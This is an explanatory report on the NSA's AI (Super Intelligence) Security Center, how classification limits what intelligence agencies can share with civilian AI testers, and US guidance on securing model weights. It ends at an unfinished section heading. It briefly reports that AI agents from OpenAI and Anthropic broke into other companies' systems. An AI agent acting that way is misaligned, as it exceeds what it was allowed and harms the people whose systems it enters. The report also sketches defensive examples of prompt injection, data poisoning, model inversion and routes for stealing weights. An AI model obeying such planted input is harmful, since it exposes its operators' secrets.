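# The NSA's AI Security Center and the Intelligence Community's Role in Frontier AI

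## The agencies, the models and the rules of secrecy

The AI Security Center is the part of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that works on protecting artificial intelligence systems from spies and hackers. The NSA founded it in 2023 and renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center in 2026. Its work is part of a larger change in the US intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that collect or analyse intelligence for the government. By late 2026 these agencies were helping to secure, test and use the most capable AI models, and to shape policy on them. Civilian agencies were testing these models too, without classified information, and what the two groups could tell each other depended on secrecy rules that predated the models. Much of the record is classified or unpublished, so a signed order, an official's claim and a news report from unnamed sources deserve different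 degrees of trust.

### The NSA and the intelligence director

The NSA has two missions. One is signals intelligence, in which the agency intercepts foreign communications and supplies what it learns to policymakers and the armed forces, according to the NSA's *Mission Is Just The Beginning*. The other is the defence of national security systems. Alger (2026), in *Trump Signs National Security Memo to Bolster Military, Intelligence System Cybersecurity*, describes these as the government's most sensitive computer systems, which process classified information or support military and intelligence operations. This work ranges from warnings about hackers to the cryptography behind nuclear command and control, and the NSA also lists combined defensive and offensive operations under it. The missions can conflict when the agency finds an unreported flaw in common software, because its collectors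 could exploit the flaw while its defenders would want it patched.

On the defensive side, the NSA's director serves as "National Manager" for national security systems under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). In an emergency, the director may order the head of any agency to take any lawful action to protect such a system, on a reasonable suspicion of a serious threat. This power covers the classified networks of civilian departments and systems that contractors run for an agency. It does not cover ordinary civilian networks, or an AI company's own servers unless the company is running a national security system for the government.

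The AI Security Center is part of this defensive mission. Its stated purpose is the secure adoption of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines the task as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which covers the training data and the model as well as the surrounding network.

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees the 18 agencies, supported by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Congress created the post in 2004, after the commission on the September 11 attacks recommended an intelligence chief who would not also have to run the CIA. The DNI is the President's principal intelligence adviser, sets priorities for collection and analysis, and directs how the agencies divide the National Intelligence Program budget, for which the administration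 requested $81.9 billion in fiscal year 2026. These figures and powers come from the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2025). A statute published on govinfo, the government's publishing service, also gives the DNI access to all national intelligence that any federal agency collects, unless the President directs otherwise or another law prevents it.

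The DNI has less authority over the NSA than the title suggests. The NSA is part of the intelligence community, but it is also a combat support agency of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Before the DNI existed, critics complained that the NSA and other Defense Department agencies answered more readily to the armed services than to national policymakers (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The 2004 law gave the new director more authority but left the NSA in the Defense Department.

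The June 2026 executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026), follows the same arrangement. It assigns its main tasks to the Secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security, and to the Secretary of War "through" the NSA director, and never names the DNI. ODNI also had fewer staff to assign to AI. In August 2025 it announced that it would cut its staff by more than 40 per cent and close its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, according to the Congressional Research Service. Jay Clayton was DNI in October 2026, when President Trump also put him in charge of AI policy, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

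### The civilian agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main civilian tester of AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and it too was renamed in 2026. The NIST page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's primary point of contact for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. The page lists the intelligence community among the bodies CAISI coordinates with, but CAISI leads only the unclassified work.

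The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. It can issue binding directives to civilian agencies. The Federal Register text of the June 2026 order adds a duty to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. CISA therefore needs to know what a model can break into, in a form it can share with people without security clearances.

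The Energy Department differs from both because it looks after the country's nuclear weapons and runs national laboratories where cleared scientists work with secret data. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that told the Energy Secretary, the Secretary of Defense, the DNI and the NSA (through its AI Security Center) to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises those tasks. The memorandum, formally the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is addressed to Energy and Homeland Security, among others, but not to Commerce. The address list shows which departments the White House counted as part of the national security side of AI, though it does not settle who may see which secrets.

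### Frontier models and why they concern intelligence agencies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The June 2026 order defines a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", by hacking ability above a secret threshold. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* ties the broader term to that test, but a model can be at the frontier in mathematics or biology without falling under the order.

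Developers train such a model by having a computer repeatedly predict pieces of text or other data, compare its predictions with the right answers, and adjust a very large set of numbers to reduce the error. The finished numbers are the model's weights. They hold nearly everything the developer paid for in training, and they fit in files that a thief can copy. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model where the developer can't monitor it, and can train it further to remove its refusals. Some companies publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight. A company that keeps its weights private cannot undo a theft.

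The risk of theft is one reason intelligence agencies take an interest in frontier models. The June 2026 order makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and the memorandum that followed directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). An agency that intercepts foreign communications may learn of a planned theft before the targeted company does.

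The immediate cause of the order was the arrival of new AI models, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people, according to the Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The NSA has an unusual basis for judging such models because its own staff also find and exploit software flaws.

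A tester who asks a model about a chemical or nuclear weapon has to know whether the answer is correct, and for the most dangerous questions the correct answer may be secret. Foreign rivals present a more familiar intelligence problem, since anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but learning about the developer's plans or unreleased models may require intelligence collection.

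The newest concern is AI agents acting outside their instructions. These systems carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. The intelligence agencies have no obvious advantage in dealing with this problem, because the best evidence of what an AI agent did is in the developer's logs. These are usually in the United States, where the law restricts what the agencies may collect.

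### How classification works

Classification is the government's system for restricting information whose release would harm national security. Congress has legislated on parts of it, but presidents have more often set the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The order in that title dates from December 2009, and the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces it in full. It sets three levels by the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause:

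| Level | Expected damage to national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | "damage" |
| Secret | "serious damage" |
| Top Secret | "exceptionally grave damage" |

An official may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. The information must also fall into a listed category, and several categories could cover an AI test, including intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. Because of the first condition, a company that discovers through its own tests that its model can attack a power grid is normally free to publish the finding or keep it private (nuclear weapons data fall under a separate law), whereas the same finding can be Top Secret if the NSA makes it.

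A person needs three things to read classified information: a clearance (an agency's decision that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". The Obama White House order defines the last as a finding that the person requires the specific information for an authorised government function. Neither rank nor a Top Secret clearance establishes this need.

Some information has further access restrictions. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material that the agencies divide into compartments by source or method, and they admit people to each compartment by name. Special access programs work in a similar way for other very sensitive subjects. People read compartmented material in accredited rooms, which security officers have inspected for locks, soundproofing and electronic leaks, and they leave their phones outside. The government runs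 separate computer systems for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret/SCI work.

### One test result on its way to a civilian official

Suppose an NSA analyst with a Top Secret clearance gives a new frontier model a copy of the software that controls pumps at water plants. The model finds an unreported flaw and writes a working attack. An official at CAISI who is testing the same model would find this result useful but has no clearance. The 2009 order and the 2026 memorandum on national security systems would govern this case.

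Classification can keep a test result from reaching CAISI. The analyst sets the level by following a classification guide, a written list of what the agency keeps secret and at which level. Flaws in infrastructure are eligible for classification. If the test borrowed a technique from the NSA's own foreign operations, the result may also reveal an intelligence method and go into a compartment. But the order forbids officials to classify a result when the need to do so is in significant doubt, and requires them to choose the lower level when the level is in doubt. A result with nothing secret in it could go to CAISI the same day, if the NSA's ordinary release rules allowed it.

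If the result is secret, whether the NSA may share it also depends on where the information came from. An agency may normally pass another agency's classified information to a third agency whose staff meet the access rules, but the originating agency can mark a document so that nobody may pass it on without its permission. If the analyst's test used a flaw that the CIA had supplied under such a marking, the NSA would have to ask the CIA before telling Commerce anything about it.

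The CAISI official also lacks a clearance. Agencies must establish that a person needs access before they begin the clearance procedure, and it is hard for the official to show a need for a result they have not heard of, so someone who already has access must make the case. Even with a clearance, need to know remains a matter of judgement, and the order's definition supports opposite conclusions. A cautious NSA manager could point out that CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and can do that job without the NSA's findings. Another manager could conclude that CAISI plainly needs the findings because it tests the same model for the same danger.

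Even with the clearance and the permission, the official cannot open the file at their desk, because it is on a Top Secret network that their desk computer is not connected to. Moving data between networks of different classification levels requires a "cross-domain solution", a controlled gateway. Under the White House memorandum on national security systems, the NSA director sets the requirements for these gateways and tests them. A gateway can transfer a file that someone has approved for the lower network, but it does not lower the file's classification. Without that approval, the official has to travel to an accredited room. In June 2026 the White House was still asking for a report, due within 90 days, on how to provide civilian agencies with cloud computing at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

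An official who has read the result is still not free to use it. Anyone who summarises classified information must carry its markings into the new document, so a single sentence drawn from the NSA's finding could make CAISI's unclassified evaluation classified. The official also could not warn the developer's engineers unless they held clearances and met the same need-to-know test.

The order offers a way round most of these obstacles. Whenever practicable, officials should put the secret part in a separate annex, or write a version that is unclassified or classified at the lowest possible level. The analyst might then tell CAISI that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in industrial control software, without naming the product or describing the flaw or the method. The warning would be useful, but CAISI could not reproduce or check it, and a water utility would not learn which pump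 controller to patch.

A stronger exception allows an agency head or a designee to disclose classified information to people without clearances in an emergency, when an imminent threat to life or the defence of the homeland requires it. An ongoing attack on a water plant would probably qualify. A laboratory result about what a model could do is much harder to fit under that wording, even though the test is run to give early warning.

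Official policy also discourages excessive secrecy. The Obama White House order directs agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to those who qualify, forbids classification to hide mistakes or embarrassment, and provides for sanctions against officials who improperly classify information as well as those who leak it. In practice, a leak leaves evidence and a culprit, while a warning that never reached CAISI may leave no trace outside the NSA. The order encourages people who hold classified information to challenge its classification, but an official who never received the information cannot use that procedure.

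The cases from the founding of the AI Security Center in 2023 to the agent break-ins of 2026 involve different risks and agencies, but they all raise the questions of what the intelligence agencies can see and whom they can tell.

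## The AI Security Center from 2023 to 2026

General Paul Nakasone announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 September 2023. He had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, which handles the military's cyber warfare, since May 2018, and was about to hand both posts to his deputy. The new center brought together the NSA's existing work on AI security, as Clark reported in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (2023).

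Nakasone's main concern was theft. He said the United States led in AI but should not take that lead for granted. Adversaries had stolen American intellectual property for decades, and he expected them to target American advances in AI and to corrupt the country's use of the technology. He particularly stressed China. According to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), the decision to create the center followed an NSA study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. Neither news report gives an example of a stolen or sabotaged model, so the public case for the center rested on the NSA's judgement and on thefts of other technology.

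The NSA's definition of AI security, which is protecting systems from learning, doing or revealing the wrong thing, comes from this speech. For example, an attacker might slip false examples into a system's training data, someone might give it an input that makes it ignore its instructions, or a user might get it to reveal information it should have withheld. On a classified network, such a leak could break the need-to-know rule, because a model trained on intelligence reports might repeat one to an analyst with no right to see it.

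Nakasone put the center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the agency works with private industry and international partners to protect defence contractors from foreign hackers. News reports of the speech don't quote a reason for this choice, but the location suited the partners he named: American industry, national laboratories, universities, other intelligence and defence agencies, and some foreign governments. Much of the expertise on how AI models work and fail was in companies and universities, where most people have no security clearance. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center already had working relationships with companies, which a new office elsewhere in the NSA would have had to build.

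### Tasks and users

Nakasone said the center would be the NSA's focal point for using foreign intelligence to protect AI, and would contribute to best-practice guidelines, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. A civilian agency could not easily copy the intelligence work. For example, if the NSA intercepted messages in which foreign hackers discussed a way to manipulate a language model, the center could work out a defence and pass it to the people running such models on military networks. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because a warning drawn from intercepted messages would normally be classified.

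The center's page on the NSA website says that staff also "detect and counter" weaknesses in AI systems that affect the United States and its allies, and that they bring "a hacker mindset to defense". It says they will intervene pre-emptively but does not explain where or how. The page treats AI security as an extension of secure software development that also covers the training software and the process engineers use to update a model.

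The center's users are defence contractors and the managers of national security systems. Hospitals and banks that buy chatbots are not among them, though their staff can read the center's unclassified publications. AI developers are mainly partners that can choose to exchange information with the center. They are users only if they are also defence contractors or run national security systems.

General Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor, described the center's value in similar terms at a conference in Washington in 2024. According to Clark's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, he cited the protection of intellectual property and the defence of models "to ensure that they're being used properly". The article opens with his view that the center was producing benefits, but gives no figures and no example of an attack the center had stopped.

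### The statutes that name the center

Congress wrote the center into law in December 2024, fifteen months after Nakasone's speech. Section 6504 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, passed as part of that year's defence act, required the NSA director to establish an AI Security Center within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 90 days. The center already existed, so the section formalised it, as Federal News Network's *here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024) put it.

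*FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, gives the center two specific functions. The center must develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", which the section defines as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine that system or an adjacent one. It must also promote secure ways of adopting AI among managers of national security systems and defence contractors. A further clause allows any other function that the director considers appropriate, so the director can widen the center's work without returning to Congress. The clause doesn't create any new power over companies.

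The section also bars the director from abolishing the center until December 2027, three years after the act became law. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report that explains the decision and addresses the center's effectiveness and the competing uses for its resources.

An earlier Senate version would have given the center a larger role. The June 2024 bill, summarised in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), included a research test bed, coordination with NIST and access to companies' proprietary models for qualified researchers. None of these is in the section that became law, which covers only guidance and promotion. The test bed and the access would have given the center a statutory part in studying commercial models. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum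 later gave the center a testing task, but a president could rescind the memorandum, and President Trump did so.

Congress gave the center another duty in Section 6601 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. The center must produce guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the points in its development and supply chain where a foreign government would gain most from access. This duty is broader than the center's original two because it concerns AI technology in general, and the director may share the guidance with research bodies and private companies that have no defence contract.

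Section 6601 requires the director to publish that guidance but allows publication "at unclassified or classified levels", so a wholly classified document would apparently meet the requirement. The section allows the NSA to share the guidance with companies, but a classified document would be of little use to a start-up with valuable model weights and no cleared staff.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 20 May 2026. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the President had to sign it before it could become law, so at that stage the center's statutory mandate still came from sections 6504 and 6601.

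### The National Manager and the limits of the role

The center also draws authority from the NSA director's second role as National Manager for national security systems. In that role, the director can issue the emergency directives described earlier, and can therefore turn the center's advice into an order. The role is older than the center. President Trump restated it on 12 June 2026, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum* (2026), and rescinded the two earlier directives on the subject, from 1990 and 2022.

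The new White House memorandum makes the National Manager responsible for setting minimum standards for cryptography, running a technical center that certifies the security of national security systems, assessing the condition of those systems across the government, and circulating warnings about threats to them. Agencies must keep an inventory of their national security systems and make it available to the National Manager. The National Manager may also examine a system for weaknesses that foreign spies could exploit, after advising the chief information officer of the agency that owns it.

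The NSA director shares authority over these systems with the Committee on National Security Systems, which the memorandum re-established. The committee sets the permanent rules, while the director keeps the power to act alone in an emergency. Its chair comes from the National Security Council staff, and its members are the NSA director, the DNI, the Secretary of War and the director of the Office of Management and Budget, each acting through a deputy or an information officer. The Secretary of Commerce and the head of CISA may only recommend advisers. The committee's directives bind every agency that owns or runs such a system. The committee must review the standing orders that the National Manager issued under the 2022 rules and move the ones worth keeping into its own directives. The NSA director is then to rescind the originals.

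For example, the center might discover that an attacker could use a specially written document to make a language model on a military network send out secret files. It could warn the network's managers and suggest a fix, which they could accept or ignore. If the danger were substantial, the NSA director could order the Secretary of War to disconnect the model from the network. The developer would receive no order. It would have a commercial reason to repair the model because a customer had switched it off, but it could keep selling the same model to everyone else.

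None of the three texts gives the center the power to license a frontier model, inspect a developer's offices, demand its weights or test results, delay a release or impose a fine. The two statutes task the center with writing guidance and persuading users to follow it, and Section 6601 makes collaboration with companies voluntary. The memorandum allows the NSA director to request information from the heads of agencies and says the director "may partner" with the private sector. Even the June 2026 order on early access to new models created a voluntary framework (heise online, *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*). The memorandum's rules do bind contractors that operate national security systems for an agency (National Law Review, 2026), but only for those systems.

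Because of this legal position, the center generally has to rely on companies to tell it how well they guard their model weights and what their unreleased models can do. It can otherwise draw on foreign intelligence and on the models on agencies' own classified networks.

### What the center has published

The NSA lists its AI announcements on a news page. They include technical guidance, most of it produced jointly with CISA or foreign agencies. The NSA calls its short technical guides "Cybersecurity Information Sheets".

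| Date | Title or subject | Type | Issued by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | Information sheet | NSA, CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partners |
| 15 April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Information sheet | NSA |
| 30 July 2024 | Taking part in bodies that set technical standards | Report | NSA and CISA |
| 12 September 2024 | *AI and the Future of National Security* | Podcast episode | NSA |
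| 22 May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | Information sheet | AI Security Center and partners |
| 3 December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | Information sheet | NSA, CISA, Australia's Cyber Security Centre and others |
| 22 June 2026 | AI and the changing risk of cyberattacks | Statement | Heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies |

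The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with one another. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines.

Only the May 2025 announcement names the center as the issuer. Federal News Network also credits the center with the April 2024 sheet, calling it the center's first unclassified guidance. The NSA may have published other work without the "AI" tag that puts an item on this list. The listed items are public statements and general advice on protecting AI systems. None is a report on tests of a particular model, and they don't include which models the NSA had examined or what weaknesses it had found.

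The NSA's September 2024 podcast introduced Tahira Mammen as the center's chief. The agency has said little publicly about the center's size, and the center's web page gives no staff count or budget. The NSA as a whole is thought to employ more than 30,000 people, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post report.

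Intelligence spending is secret partly by law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) puts the amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule, which the appropriations committees and the President may see but the public may not. The act publishes some figures, including $666,173,000 for the DNI's community management account, but Section 6504 gives none for the AI Security Center. The center may also have written classified assessments, so its published guidance is a poor measure of how much work it does.

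### The change of name

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaced the words "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch. The order, number 14434 (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*), followed a White House meeting with technology executives (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Its stated reason is that the old term no longer adequately describes the technology. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes another aim, to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

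The order applies to letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. Agencies do not have to change older regulations, contracts or presidential orders. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every field, but the order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, is much broader. It gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, which includes ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that the President's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition and advise whether Congress should change the wording of existing laws.

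The NSA accordingly renamed the center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The center received no new tasks, and its web page defines "SI security" as Nakasone defined AI security in 2023. Its legal name is still the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, because an executive order cannot amend sections 6504 and 6601. Older publications use the old name, so searches for the center's work have to include both.

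### The 2026 reorganization

A larger change had begun a few weeks before. General Joshua Rudd, who became head of the NSA and Cyber Command in March 2026, told the NSA's workforce in early September that he would reorganise the agency around five "mission centers" covering China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The Washington Post broke the story on 13 September. Matishak (2026) confirmed the outline the same day in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, citing his own sources, who said the main purpose was to get intelligence to military commanders faster. Both accounts rely on anonymous current and former officials, and the NSA did not respond to either outlet's request for comment.

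The AI mission center and the AI Security Center are different bodies. The mission center is one of the agency's new top-level organisations, and Infobae reports that its director will in effect have the powers of a deputy NSA director. The AI Security Center is a specialised unit two levels further down, inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Matishak's sources said that Rudd had already chosen the head of the AI mission center, but the reports do not explain how much of that person's work will involve using AI for intelligence and how much will involve protecting AI systems from attack.

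Mission directors were to submit plans by the end of September and the new organisations were to start work in mid-October, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*, which relays the Post's reporting. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, also gives October as the expected start. The target for "full operational capability", the military's term for when a unit can carry out all its required missions, was January 2027. One former official told the Post that Rudd had admitted the NSA did not yet know how to make the change and would rush into decisions it could reverse if they proved wrong.

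The January date looks optimistic given earlier attempts. The last reorganisation on this scale, about a decade earlier, tried to merge the NSA's offensive and defensive staffs and was supposed to take two years. A former official told the Post that it was still unfinished, and Matishak found that current and former staff regarded it as a failure. The NSA abandoned another plan from around the start of President Trump's second term.

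Matishak writes that the mission centers will replace the existing directorates, while the Post's account leaves open whether they will replace the old divisions or operate on top of them. Matishak also writes that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear. If it closed or moved, the AI Security Center would have to move with it or find another home, most likely the mission center for AI or the one for cybersecurity.

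It is not publicly known what happened to either center. The AI Security Center's web page still places it within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The page uses the new name, so someone at the NSA must have edited it after the September order. But the statement that the center "will be located" there seems to be text from the 2023 launch with only the name changed, so it is weak evidence of where the staff work now.

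The statute is a stronger reason to expect the AI Security Center to survive in some form, since Rudd cannot lawfully abolish it before December 2027. Whether he could move it is less clear, because Section 6504 required the director to establish the center within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center but has no rule for what happens if that parent body ceases to exist. The section also sets no minimum staff or budget, so Rudd could lawfully shrink the center to a small office.

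What happens to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center may matter more to companies than the name of the unit inside it. The center was the part of the NSA where outsiders could discuss threats with the agency's defenders. If a new AI mission center takes over that work and also uses AI to collect intelligence, the conflict between the NSA's two missions could make developers hesitate to report weaknesses in their models.

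## Guidance on protecting model weights

In December 2025 Congress told the NSA to write guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the public policy research organisation RAND, explains why a model's weights are the item most worth stealing. A thief who has them avoids the cost of training. The thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, the fixed structure that the weights fit into, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) cost less than half a cent.

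Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, and an engineer can memorize it. Much of the training data comes from public sources. But a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who use the model never need to read the whole file.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. These cases are weak evidence of how often foreign intelligence services try to steal weights.

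### Routes to the weights

A thief may break in from outside, through a flaw in the developer's software or with an employee's stolen password. An insider, such as an employee or contractor who works with the model, has less need to break in because they already have permission to use some of the systems around it. Other attacks go through a supplier, such as the cloud company that hosts the model or the maker of a program that runs beside it. Someone with physical access to a data centre might also remove a disk or attach a device to a server.

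A control that blocks one route to stealing model weights often leaves others open. For example, stronger passwords do not stop an engineer who already has a valid login, nor do door guards stop a compromised software update.

### Slowing a thief down

The size of the weights helps the defender, because limiting outgoing traffic can make them very slow to copy. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, an intruder could copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, the same copy takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

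The model can still be used normally under such a limit because text is tiny compared with weights. One megabit per second is 125,000 bytes, or roughly 20,000 English words, every second. A service with millions of users would need more than that, and RAND notes that customers' demand for constant online access restricts how far a company can isolate its models. The developer could run the service on many groups of machines, each with its own limit, but this weakens the defence. An intruder who controlled 50 groups and copied a different part of the file from each could copy the whole file in less than two days.

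The limit is useful only if somebody notices the theft in time. Without monitoring, an intruder gets the file after three months, or after about six weeks if they first compress it to half its size, with some loss of quality. The limit also does not stop an employee who carries a disk out of the building, an administrator who can raise the limit, or a thief who finds another copy on a supplier's less protected network. An intruder can also misuse the model without copying it, by giving it tasks while it runs on the developer's machines.

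A traffic limit also does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original's answers to ordinary customers. The developer's methods can leak just as easily. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to these methods and finds that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one.

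### The April 2024 guidance

The first unclassified guidance from the NSA's AI Security Center was *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the center wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It has a short section on model weights, and several of its general controls also apply to them.

The agencies recommend limiting access to the weights to a small group of privileged users under "two-person control" and "two-person integrity", so that nobody can open the file alone and each person can notice if the other does something improper. An insider would therefore have to recruit or deceive a colleague. The agencies also recommend that administrators prove their identity in more than one way and work from computers reserved for administrative tasks.

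The agencies advise organisations to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores them separately from the encrypted data. They also recommend archiving an encrypted copy of each release with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Encrypting stored weights prevents someone who steals the disk from using them, but gives much less protection against an intruder on the machine running the model, which normally has to decrypt the weights to use them.

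The interfaces that other programs use to reach the model should also return only the data a task requires. This is meant to hinder "model inversion", in which an attacker reconstructs hidden information from a model's outputs. For example, an interface that returns only the finished answer reveals less than one that also returns the probability of every word the model considered.

The hardware advice covers attacks that do not use the network. Computers give off electrical and radio signals as they work, and a sensitive receiver can sometimes recover information from them. The agencies recommend protection against such leaks and advise organisations to disable any communication hardware they do not need, but only "as feasible".

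The guidance is more emphatic about storage, saying organisations should "aggressively isolate weight storage" in a protected vault, a separate and highly restricted part of the network, or a hardware security module. The first two options suit a frontier model better, because hardware security modules are built to hold cryptographic keys, not terabyte files.

The agencies recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs, with automatic alerts, and watching for attempts to collect large numbers of its answers. The last measure may catch distillation as well as theft. They say organisations should be able to block a suspicious user at once or cut all incoming connections to the model, and should hire outside experts to test the system before it goes live. They also recommend network monitoring and firewalls that allow only approved connections, but do not propose a cap on the volume of outgoing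 data.

These controls cover all the main routes to theft to some degree, but the agencies wrote them for organisations that run AI systems "designed and developed by another entity", on their own premises or in a private cloud, rather than for frontier developers. When it published the guidance, the NSA (2024) named owners of national security systems and defence contractors as the intended users. A contractor with a licensed copy of a model would be protecting someone else's weights. The model's developer could adopt the same controls, but the agencies refer readers to the November 2023 guidelines for design and development. The NSA and its partners addressed those guidelines to developers and providers as well as system owners.

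The April 2024 guidance is advice, and organisations may adapt it to their own risks. It sets no deadline, penalty or procedure for checking compliance. Customers can put pressure on a developer by following its suggestion to write security requirements into the contract and insist on a "threat model", the developer's own account of how someone might attack the system.

### Data security and AI agents

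In 2024 the center planned further guides with foreign partners on topics including data security, model security, model testing and incident response, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. The next guide, on data security, came out in May 2025. HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*, which reproduces the press release, lists practices such as using digital signatures for approved changes to data, recording where data came from, and using trusted computing infrastructure. The guidance deals with three risks: a compromised data supplier, deliberate tampering, and "data drift", the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate.

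For weights, the main addition is protection against sabotage. An enemy who corrupts the training data can influence the finished weights without touching the file, so two-person control over the file would not prevent this. As before, the advice is optional, and its stated audience is system owners and administrators in the Defense Department, national security systems and the defence industry.

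AI agents complicate access control because an agent needs accounts and permissions to do its work. The 2024 guidance does not discuss whether an agent can count as one of the two people who must approve access to the weights, or who is responsible if an agent misuses a password. The only 2026 item on the NSA's list of AI announcements, the June Five Eyes statement, is a general call to act quickly as AI changes the risk of cyberattacks.

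The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would address part of the problem. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that section 703 would have the DNI issue policy guidance on the use of agents. The intelligence community's chief AI officer would review whether current systems adequately control the information that agents can reach. The guidance would be for intelligence agencies, so a developer running thousands of agents on its own network would not have to follow it.

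The 2026 memorandum on AI in national security has a similar limit. In section 5(e), the White House gave the DNI, the Secretary of War and the NSA director 120 days to write a joint strategy with "baseline AI security practices". The strategy is for the "national security enterprise", which means the Department of War, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role. Section 5(f) sets the same deadline for standard methods of testing high-security AI systems. Officials may publish these methods where appropriate, so developers might be able to use them voluntarily.

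### RAND's five security levels

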